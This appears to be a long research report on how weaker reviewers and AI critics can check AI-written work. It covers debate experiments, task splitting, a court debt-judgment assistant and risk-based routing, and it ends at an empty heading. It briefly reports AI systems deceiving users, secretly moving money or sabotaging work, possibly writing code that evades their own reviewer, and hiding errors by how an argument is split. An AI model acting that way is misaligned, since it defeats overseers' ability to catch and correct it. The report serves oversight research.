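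The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have helped the AI, although the researchers regard it as a handicap, because a list of five leaves out minor points that a human reviewer with no limit would include. When two experts rated the same criticism, they disagreed 14% of the time about whether it was correct. Experts marked about the same share of GPT-5.2's criticisms as wrong, so some of these "mistakes" are probably matters of opinion. Stronger models have come out since, so today's critics may do better than any in the table.

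A second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. Pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

### Debate between two AI systems

An office worker who gets a critic's comment still has to decide whether it is right. Debate, a scalable-oversight proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is meant to help with this. Its proponents hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If one system argues that the heat pumps kept their efficiency, the other can point to the 1.8 in the table, and the first has to account for that figure.

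*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several AI models as judges. Each question paired a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. Judges picked a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and picked again. The researchers arranged for about half of the people to start with a false belief about the general topic.

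| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small open model) | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. When the researchers told some AI judges to start from true beliefs and others from false ones, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but most other models didn't gain significantly.

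The human gain from debate is modest, since guessing would get 50%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Final accuracy was about nine points higher with debate. Judging from the percentages, the groups had roughly 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance.

A company that only wanted correct answers to these questions would have done better using one of the stronger AI judges, without debate or human judges. Debate is for situations where nobody can be sure that the AI judge is honest or competent, but a human judge with 58% accuracy is a weak safeguard.

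Combining several people's judgments helped more. After the debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also predicted accuracy here, unlike among the specialists in the DeepFact study. In the groups that read debates, 61% of all judgments were correct. Among the 28% of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct.

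### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for why AI judges only sometimes gain from debate. In their version of debate, one model answers a programming or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees and why, without having to take the opposite side. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct.

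The critic improved judgments in three of five model pairings, compared with a judge who heard only from the model that gave the answer. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a score that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight, and came mostly from rejecting wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims against the problem. In the two of the five critic-judge pairings that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the problems all had answers that a computer could verify, which most claims in a business report don't.

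Still, the result suggests that a company can stop after an answer, a critique and a verdict, since one critique gave almost all of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Before relying on this, the company can run a cheap test by giving the critic and the judge the same items with known answers. If the critic doesn't score clearly higher than the judge, there is little reason to pay for it.

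### When help makes people surer of a wrong answer

The human judges in the debate experiments didn't know which answer an AI system preferred, but an office worker checking a report has already read the AI's answer. Experiments on that situation have had more discouraging results.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies using difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people talked with an AI model that had answered exactly three of their four questions correctly. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's original answers.

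Half the participants had first read arguments for both answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it is at most a promising lead. It fits the idea that people need to see the case against an answer before they will doubt it.

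The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

The group with the list of suggested questions was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert somewhere useful. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, including when it was wrong. Ten people who never saw an AI answer were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored close to the bottom.

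The models are old, but better ones would probably make this problem worse, because people would have more reason to expect the answer to be right. With the heat-pump report, the office worker might search for heat pumps at −20 °C, find several pages correctly saying that modern pumps run at that temperature, and become surer of a false sentence about their efficiency. The specialists in the DeepFact study gained far more from AI help, perhaps because they could tell which of two arguments had the stronger evidence.

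### Critics that accept what their tools report

Automated critics can make the office worker's mistake too. Many use other software, such as static analysers, which look for faults in code without running it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested what happens when such a tool is wrong.

Researchers gave AI models functions from real programs, some with a security flaw and some with the flaw repaired, along with notes from an analyser. Some notes were true. Some were false assurances, for example that line 12 checks a value before the program uses it, when that line does not. Others were false alarms that a check was missing. The models could have refuted either kind of false note by reading the code.

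False assurances lowered accuracy the most. DeepSeek's chat model found 75% of the flaws when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. In a follow-up with seven newer models, four did significantly worse with false assurances, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 set-ups. They often raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

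The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to verify each note, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could spot most of the false assurances, but usually didn't unless asked directly to verify them.

Better instructions didn't reliably help the model find flaws when notes about the code contained false assurances. When Liu and Gao labelled the assurances as claims to verify, the share of flaws found rose from 64% to 82%, but on new functions the gain was only seven percentage points and could have been chance. Removing the assurances made the model miss more flaws when the notes were true. Adding a separate step in which the model checked each note against the code worked better. Refuted notes were then labelled as refuted in the audit. This raised DeepSeek's detection under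 false assurances from 54% to 66% on new functions, without lowering detection when the notes were true. A second model gained six points, which could be chance. The step also doubles the number of calls to the model.

This matters for reports because AI agents often say they have checked their own work. If "verified against the trial data" appears beside the false sentence in the heat-pump report, a critic may move on to the next claim. The company could have the critic check every such statement separately before reading the whole report.

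### What a critic needs to run without a person

OpenAI already lets a separate AI agent approve or deny some of its coding agents' riskier actions without asking a person. For a company that wants to do the same with reports, the hardest requirement is that the critic catch enough of the serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that a critic misses fewer than 5% of one kind of serious error, the company has to plant 59 such errors, and the critic has to catch them all. None of the AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* came close to that catch rate, so a critic like them shouldn't be the only check on a figure such as the size of an electricity supply. It may be good enough for background paragraphs, which often get no check at all otherwise.

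The critic also needs access to the evidence and some independence from the system whose work it checks. OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same model, and Trębacz warns that it could learn to write code that gets past its own review. OpenAI watches for this by comparing the reviewer's results on AI-written and human-written code, and Trębacz and colleagues conclude that it remains similarly effective on both. Its comments led to changes 46% of the time on AI-written code and 53% of the time on human-written code. Those rates are consistent with that conclusion, but they could also mean that the reviewer is slightly worse at finding what matters in its own code. With small computing budgets, it missed more known bugs in AI-written code than in human-written code. A critic from a different developer is a sensible precaution, although different models, and people too, can still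 miss the same errors.

When the critic runs without a person, a comment alone won't stop a report from going out. Somebody also has to decide in advance whether a flag holds back the report, returns it for correction or sends the sentence to an engineer.

False alarms are easier to notice than missed errors, because people complain about them and then stop reading the comments. A fall in the share of comments that lead to changes is an early sign of this problem. Missed errors draw no complaints, since the critic's output looks the same whether the report is sound or the critic overlooked something. Trębacz has already seen developers start to treat a clean review as proof that code is safe. OpenAI therefore also tracks how often approved code later needs a bug fix, and reports that this has become less common. A company can do the same by recording every error later found in a report the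 critic had passed.

Planted errors give an earlier warning. The company can plant the same false sentence in two copies of a report and add a note to one copy saying that the agent has verified the sentence. If the critic catches the error only in the copy without the note, it is accepting the agent's assurances without checking them.

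## Narrowing the task so that a non-expert can check it

The remaining option is to narrow the task by giving the office worker questions they can answer without knowing about heat pumps. Someone who knows more about them still has to write the questions, but many reviewers can then use them.

### How to narrow a task

For the false sentence in the heat-pump report, the method has four steps:

1. Split the output into separate claims. The sentence "In a field trial, the pumps kept their rated efficiency down to −20 °C" makes at least two: that the trial reached −20 °C, and that the efficiency there equalled the rated figure.
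2. Attach the source passage to each claim. Here that is the trial report's table, with coefficients of 3.9 and 1.8.
3. Write down what counts as a pass. An engineer might decide that the pumps "kept" their efficiency if the coefficient at −20 °C is within 5% of the rated one.
4. Ask a question that the reviewer can answer from the page, such as "What coefficient does the table give at −20 °C, and is it at least 3.7?"

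The office worker reads 1.8 and fails the claim, without having to know what a coefficient of performance is.

An AI model can do much of the splitting and attaching. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) includes prompts that break an AI answer into claims, extract source passages that support or contradict each one, and label whether a passage reports the source's own findings or repeats earlier research. Reviewers need the contradicting passages because a search for support alone might return only the statement that the pumps kept running at −20 °C. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that splitting can drop claims, including false ones, or add claims that the text never made, so reviewers should see the original sentence beside its parts.

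Reviewers need the source passage itself on the page, not just a link to it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims in Google's AI-written search summaries with the full text of the pages they cited. Of these, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages and another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, though some mismatches may be measurement errors. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes checking each data point in a long report by hand as very laborious and often unreliable.

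Writing the pass criteria takes the most expertise. For *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of AI research agents, experts wrote 4,014 pass-or-fail requirements for reports, an average of 19.8 per task. Each one makes sense on its own, and about 40% name a specific number, event or document. Such requirements start from what the reader needs, so they can cover things the report omits, unlike a list made by splitting up the report.

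### Seven questions about a debt

The best test of this approach comes from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, a ruling made without hearing the other side. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the creditor's paperwork. The court sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year. Its research attorneys spend an estimated four minutes on each and have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time.

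*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted the creditor's request. It found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

The Stanford-led team worked with judges and court attorneys to turn the law on purchased debts into written guidelines for seven requirements:

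- The creditor requests no more than the original complaint asked for.
- The complaint includes a contract or statement showing that the defendant agreed to the debt.
- Somebody with personal knowledge of the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury.
- The complaint gives the balance at the time the lender wrote off the debt, and sworn evidence supports it.
- The complaint gives the date of the last payment, sworn evidence supports it, and the creditor sued within four years of that date.
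- The complaint gives the debtor's name and last known address, and sworn evidence supports the address.
- The complaint names every later buyer of the debt, and sworn evidence supports the chain of ownership.

The guidelines split each requirement into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint states a date of last payment. A case fails the requirement if it fails any of these questions.

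A lawyer on the team trained law students working as research assistants to apply the guidelines. Three students labelled each case independently, and the majority answer counted as correct. They spent an average of 14.1 minutes on a case, about three and a half times as long as the court's attorneys. At that speed, 30,000 cases would take about 7,000 hours a year instead of 2,000. Even with clear questions, the work didn't fit the time available, because the files average 55 pages and somebody still has to find the evidence. The students also disagreed sometimes, and their labels on the last-payment requirement matched 88% of the time.

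The team then built an AI assistant to find the evidence. It searches the file, extracts the relevant quotes and tables, looks for each one in the original documents, and discards any it can't find. It uses the rest to write a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that links to the highlighted passages. The team chose this design because people can check evidence, while a free-form explanation may simply persuade them.

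### What the assistant added

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students. The students first attended an 80-minute training session, designed with a court attorney, that included practice cases and printed reference materials. Each then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. All the students had the checklist of requirements, but only a randomly chosen group saw the assistant's recommendations.

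On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate per requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and 12.8 seconds faster (25.9%). Each group completed 204 case reviews, and the table shows the share of defects each group caught. The other two requirements had no defects.

| Requirement | Defects to find | Caught without the assistant | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
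| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Written-off balance | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 50% | 50% |

Combined, these figures give a catch rate of about 75% without the assistant and 84% with it. The reported accuracies also imply that false alarms on these five requirements fell from about 130 to about 70. So the assisted students were better at telling sound cases from defective ones, not just more likely to object. The individual rows are less reliable. Worledge and colleagues note that some of the changes, including the jump from 61% to 94%, depend on one or two cases.

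The assistant saved the most time on requirements where people had to search many pages for one fact. Students caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that an unassisted student had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone. That would be complementarity, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

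Both groups had the checklist, so the experiment measures the effect of adding cited recommendations to a narrowed task, not the effect of narrowing the task. The checklist and the extra time may have mattered more than the assistant. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Unassisted students rejected 73% of cases with such defects, but they had more than twice as long as the attorneys, so the study can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the extra time.

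The law students were only partly non-experts, because they were new to debt collection cases but already knew legal vocabulary and how to read a case file. The equivalent for the heat-pump report would be an engineering student, not an office worker. The court is considering giving this work to clerks, and many law graduates become clerks, so the students were reasonable stand-ins. An untrained person could probably compare two dates just as well, but might struggle to decide whether a declaration shows "personal knowledge" of the records. Experienced court staff might also use the assistant differently from students who had just learned the task.

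### When splitting loses the question

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with lay people. The AI model GPT-5-mini split each question into parts, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. Parts rated below 0.8 went to people recruited online, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. On average, it split each question into about nine parts and sent a fifth of them to people.

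The researchers tested this on questions where the model had been least confident. The table combines three sets of questions about deception and compares the results with those of people and the AI working separately.

| Type of question | Questions | People alone | AI alone | AI splits, people help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18.2% |
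| Facts that need a search (FACTS Search) | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| Puzzles and reasoning (BIG-Bench) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 52.9% | 82.4% | 0% |

The gains from splitting questions into parts are less impressive than they look. On QuALITY, splitting beat unaided people by 25 points, but only 0.5% of the parts went to a person, and the result equalled the AI's score alone. The 18-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam amounts to two questions out of 11. The search questions are the most convincing case, because people answered nearly half of the parts and each part was a fact they could look up, but the gain over people alone was still just two questions out of 20. Across all 122 questions, accuracy with splitting was 29.5%, lower than for people alone (35.2%) or the AI alone (37.7%).

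On the deception questions, people read a conversation or a record of an AI agent's actions and had to decide whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one chat about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten parts about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model made 14 parts about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and sent none to a person. None of the parts in either case covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so a reviewer could have answered every part correctly and still missed the deception.

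Splitting the task removed the one question that mattered, though the score of zero may exaggerate the damage. About a third of the full deception set is innocent, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" would probably have got a few right. Some of the final answers may not have addressed the question.

Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write parts that test behaviour, such as whether what the assistant does in a section fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. For the science questions, the problem was mostly a lack of expertise, and the model was sometimes confident in wrong answers to the parts.

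Splitting a task works better when people can tell whether each part does its job. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), non-experts repaired 30.0% of faulty AI-written programs without help and 63.3% when a model had divided the programs into parts. That was more than the 56.7% that experts repaired without help, but experts with the same help repaired 90%, so narrowing the task didn't remove the advantage of expertise.

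### How much a series of small checks proves

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) calculates how far a reviewer can trust a whole piece of work when it passes every question they ask from a good list. It borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, where a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts its claim only after checking the answers.

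For example, an AI might claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement, such as a speaker's two sessions not overlapping. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it after a fixed number of passed checks.

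Let d be the chance that a correctly done check exposes a false claim, c the chance that the person does the check correctly, and a the chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer. With the same values in every round, a review of n checks guarantees:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ (1 − c × d)ⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

The limit on false claims holds however the AI answers, even if it adapts to earlier questions, and the reviewer doesn't need to see how the AI reached its answer. But reviewer mistakes weaken both this limit and the guarantee for true claims, because the proof assumes that a botched check may pass a false claim or fail a true one.

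If a schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, d is 1/100. A reviewer who never makes mistakes needs 299 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5%. If the reviewer judges 90% of checks correctly (c = 0.9), the number rises to 332. The guarantee that a true claim will pass then becomes worthless, since 0.9^332 is practically zero. To guarantee that a sound schedule passes 80% of the time, the reviewer could make only about one mistake in 1,300 checks, even if the AI always answered adequately. Unassisted law students judged the seven debt requirements correctly between 78% and 97% of the time.

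Random checks are a poor way to find a single error. An office worker who checks ten of the heat-pump report's 300 claims at random has at most a 3.3% chance of reaching the false one. Checking all 100 schedule requirements once is much better. A reviewer who does each check correctly 90% of the time would catch a single conflict at least 90% of the time, and could recheck any apparent conflicts to remove false alarms.

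Small checks work well when each one exposes a large share of possible errors. Zhang and colleagues give the example of multiplying two 20-by-20 grids of numbers, where a short calculation with random numbers exposes a wrong result at least half the time. They assume that a reviewer does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time and each short check correctly about 99% of the time. Redoing the full multiplication then leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result, and five short checks reduce this to 3.3%. Nobody has measured these reliabilities in people using this method. If the full multiplication were easier, the advantage of the short checks would disappear.

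### Errors that a narrow check misses

The schedule example works because the organiser can list everything that could go wrong. Nobody can do that for most reports, and checking each listed claim against its source misses several kinds of error.

An omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to verify, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI judges on medical notes with one fact removed. Each judge scored the flawed note and a complete copy. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a note contained an added or altered fact instead, they gave it the lower score 79% to 94% of the time.

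Listing the facts in the consultation transcript first, then looking for each one in the note, helped detect omissions, but most still went undetected. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with 2.7% false alarms, and another caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. People may be less prone to missing omissions, since physicians in a separate study caught them about as often as other errors. When a company plants omissions, it should leave a passing mention of some of the deleted facts elsewhere in the report, because both versions missed omissions of that kind.

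Other errors arise when correct claims are combined wrongly. Suppose the report correctly says that the building needs 100 kW of heat on the coldest day and that the pumps' coefficient at −20 °C is 1.8, but divides by 3.9 to calculate the electricity supply. Both figures match their sources, yet the result is 26 kW instead of 56. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested for a similar weakness by rearranging true statements from story summaries so that the order implied false causes. An evaluator that checked each fact separately scored 50 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best evaluator, a model that read the whole text, scored only 64, though newer models may do better.

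The company can add questions about the connections, such as "Which coefficient does this calculation use, and is it the one for −20 °C?" Software can make some of these checks more reliably than people. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes a system that checks financial claims against filed data by calculation. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. To test whether its checks catch such errors, the company should plant passages in which every sentence matches its source but a calculation, comparison or sequence is wrong.

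*SoK* also warns that a true claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. The sentence "the pumps ran throughout the trial at −20 °C" would pass a comparison with the source, but a manager might conclude that the pumps also heated the building cheaply.

A badly framed question can also let the original false sentence through. If the checklist asks "Did the pumps work at −20 °C?", the source passage supports a yes. The company can find such questions by checking whether each mistake in its log would have failed an item on the checklist. If a mistake would have passed every item, the list has a gap. An engineer can find more gaps by spot-checking reports that passed.

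Whoever produced the work shouldn't decide how to split it for checking. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how an AI system could deliberately divide an argument so that one part is wrong but nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Ordinary reports rarely contain such traps, but an agent that writes its own checklist may leave out whatever it overlooked in the report.

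### What the checks cost to design

Designing checks is expensive when every item needs its own. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent 919 hours producing 3,108 accepted scoring guides, each for a single medical case. Each guide took 17.7 minutes and cost about $29.50. In the earlier cost example, an expert could review a whole item for $20, so buying a $29.50 guide for each item would make no sense. An AI model wrote guides for about $0.02 each, and these produced much the same ranking of AI systems as the clinicians' guides. That doesn't show whether the AI-written guides would help a reviewer find a particular error.

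A reusable checklist is much cheaper per item. Suppose an expert at $120 an hour spends 100 hours designing one for the invented company, which checks 10,000 items a month, and preparing the passages with AI costs $0.25 an item. If reviewers who cost $3 an item become 25.9% faster, as the law students did, the company saves about $7,800 a month in reviewer time and spends $2,500 on preparation. The company would recover the $12,000 design cost in a little over two months, even if reviewers caught no more errors than before.

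The company also needs a set of items with known answers, to test both the checklist and the AI that finds the passages. In the default judgment study, labelling 188 cases three times took about 133 hours, on top of several rounds of revising the guidelines. The Los Angeles court is still refining its criteria, and each change requires updating the guidelines, the assistant's instructions and the test cases. Worledge and colleagues worry that building the rules into software could make it harder for the court to change them.

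## Deciding who checks each item

A routing rule can send one item to the engineer, send another to the office worker, and let a third go out unchecked. To write such a rule, a company needs some idea of how likely each item is to be wrong and how serious an error would be.

### The rule and its thresholds

Suppose an item is wrong with probability r. A check that catches a share h of errors prevents an average loss of r × h × L, where L is the loss from an error that gets through. If the check costs c, it is worth making when

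r × h × L > c, which means r > c ÷ (h × L)

In the invented monthly example, L is $400. A trained non-expert costs $3 an item and catches 50% of errors, so their check is worth its cost when r is above 3 ÷ (0.50 × 400) = 1.5%. Items with a lower risk should go out unchecked.

An expert costs $20 and catches 65% of errors, so using one is better than no check at all when r is above 7.7%. But the company could use the non-expert instead. The expert costs $17 more than the non-expert and catches 15 percentage points more of the errors, which is worth it only when r × 0.15 × $400 is more than $17, which means r is above about 28%.

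The table shows the average cost of one item, including the loss from errors that get through.

| Risk that the item is wrong | Unchecked | Trained non-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 | $5 | $21.40 |
| 5% | $20 | $13 | $27 |
| 20% | $80 | $43 | $48 |
| 40% | $160 | $83 | $76 |

The rule saves money when risk varies a lot between items. Suppose that 6,000 of the month's 10,000 items have a 0.5% risk of error, 3,500 have a 6% risk, and 500 have a 52% risk, which still makes 500 errors in total. Under the rule, the safest 6,000 go out unchecked, trained non-experts check the 3,500, and experts check the riskiest 500. Checking costs $21,500 including training, and 226 errors get through, which brings the total cost to $111,900. If trained non-experts check everything, 250 errors get through and the total cost is $131,000.

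The thresholds also depend on what an error would cost. Suppose two claims in the heat-pump report each have a 0.1% chance of being false. An error in the first would cost $200,000 because the claim determines the size of the electricity supply. That lowers the expert threshold to about 0.06%, so the claim should go to the engineer. An error in the second would cost $50, which raises the non-expert threshold to 12%, so nobody should check it.

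The simple rule assumes that checking never does harm. If the non-expert marks 10% of sound items as wrong, and an expert spends $20 refuting each false alarm, the lower threshold rises from 1.5% to about 2.5%. Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, show that review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the AI on the items the rule sends them. They tested a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon, which was right 92.7% of the time without review. Accuracy fell to 91.3% with a simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time.

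### What each extra check saves

Yu and colleagues also prove that a review budget has diminishing returns. The saving from checking one item doesn't depend on which other items people check, so a company can sort the items by expected saving and work down the list. Each further check is then expected to save no more than the one before.

Suppose only trained non-experts are available in the example above. Checking the riskiest 500 items costs $1,500 and prevents $52,000 in losses. Checking the next 3,500 costs $10,500 and prevents $42,000 in losses. Checking the last 6,000 costs $18,000 and prevents only $6,000 in losses, so the company would lose money by checking them.

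Reviewers' catch rate may change with the share of errors in their queue. Routing raises that share, from 5% to about 12% in this example. The increase may help reviewers notice errors but also lead them to raise more false alarms, as in the study by Epping and colleagues.

Sorting by risk alone can put items in the wrong order, because some errors are much harder for reviewers to fix than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of ordering 720 answers to finance and science questions, half of them wrong. One used only the estimated chance that an answer was wrong. The other multiplied that chance by how easily a reviewer could correct the error from the available evidence and by how serious the error was. The table shows the share of wrong answers that review would have fixed.

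| Share of answers reviewed | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by risk alone | 1.1% | 3.8% | 11.9% | 29.6% |
| Ordered by risk, ease of correction and severity | 9.7% | 17.2% | 28.4% | 44.4% |

At a 20% review budget, nearly all the answers the reviewer saw were wrong under both orders. About 102 of the errors in the better order's queue could be corrected from the evidence, compared with 43 when answers were ordered by risk alone. Returns diminished only with the better order. With risk alone, doubling the budget more than doubled the number of fixes, because the hardest errors came first.

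The test had no human reviewers, and Park and colleagues decided in advance how correctable each type of error was. The better order also had a serious weakness, because with a 20% budget it covered nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. If an office worker is unlikely to correct an item, a company should consider sending it to the engineer rather than skipping it.

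### Estimating the risk

All of this requires an estimate of r for each item. A company can base the estimate on the share of similar past items that were wrong, the AI's stated confidence, or how often the AI's answers agree across several runs.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the last method at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers to users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained an AI checker to search the web and judge whether each sentence was accurate. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict. They measured the checker's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. When confidence was 62% or lower, people recruited online judged the sentence instead.

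| Who judged the sentences | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% correct | 60.5% correct |
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence that the AI found | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences where its confidence was low, so combining them worked better than using either alone, which is called complementarity. The gain is small because people judged only 15% of the sentences. They were 10.8 points better than the AI on those, which adds 1.6 points overall.

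These figures are probably a little optimistic. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. The raters who saw the evidence also took part later than the others, and some had practised in earlier rounds, so the evidence may not explain the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Shi, Christ and colleagues found much less benefit from routing in a larger study from October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering facts, cultural knowledge, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and whether an AI agent was secretly sabotaging its work. They gathered 35,613 judgments from 416 people and combined three people's votes on each item. Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 65.3%.

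People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items. A perfect router, which always picks a correct answer if either side has one, would have raised the score from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But Sonnet was right and people were wrong on another 15.5%. A real router improves on Sonnet alone only if it sends people more items of the first kind than of the second. Sending them everything would have lowered the score by 2.8 points.

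Shi and colleagues tested routing on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. They used the best routing policy for each combination, which favors the routers. Even so, the routers averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the people or the AI was more accurate on that dataset. This is a demanding comparison, because a company may not know in advance which is more accurate. Across all 3,163 test items, sending each one to whichever side was more confident scored 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. That 0.9-point gain is statistically significant but small compared with the 12 points that a perfect router would have gained. Xu and colleagues, whose lay reviewers appear in the previous section, gained only 0.4 points from routing.

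### Why the AI's confidence is a weak guide

The routers did badly mainly because the AI's confidence didn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, Sonnet stated higher confidence in the right one about 73% of the time, and the other model, Gemini 3 Flash, did so 68% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

Confidence figures can match accuracy on average and still be useless for routing. A model that is right 65% of the time and always reports 65% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help anyone decide which items to check. Shi and colleagues adjusted the confidence figures to match accuracy across all the datasets, but within a single dataset they were still off by 14 to 18 points on average, which is too rough for a company to apply a 1.5% threshold.

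Low thresholds are difficult even with a model built to estimate risk. Yu and colleagues trained one on 1,195 days of river predictions, about 98 of which were wrong. It ranked predictions by risk of error slightly better than the original model's confidence did, but it led to higher costs, 0.567 per day compared with 0.416, where a review costs 1. In their example a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review, so the estimate has to be accurate around a risk of 1%, and 98 errors are too few for that.

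The most dangerous errors are those the AI makes with high confidence. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times on 39 items that people judged correctly. The router left these items with Sonnet because it treated unanimous answers as certain. Across the three datasets about unsafe or deceptive behaviour, three different routers all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have made.

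### Why the two studies differ

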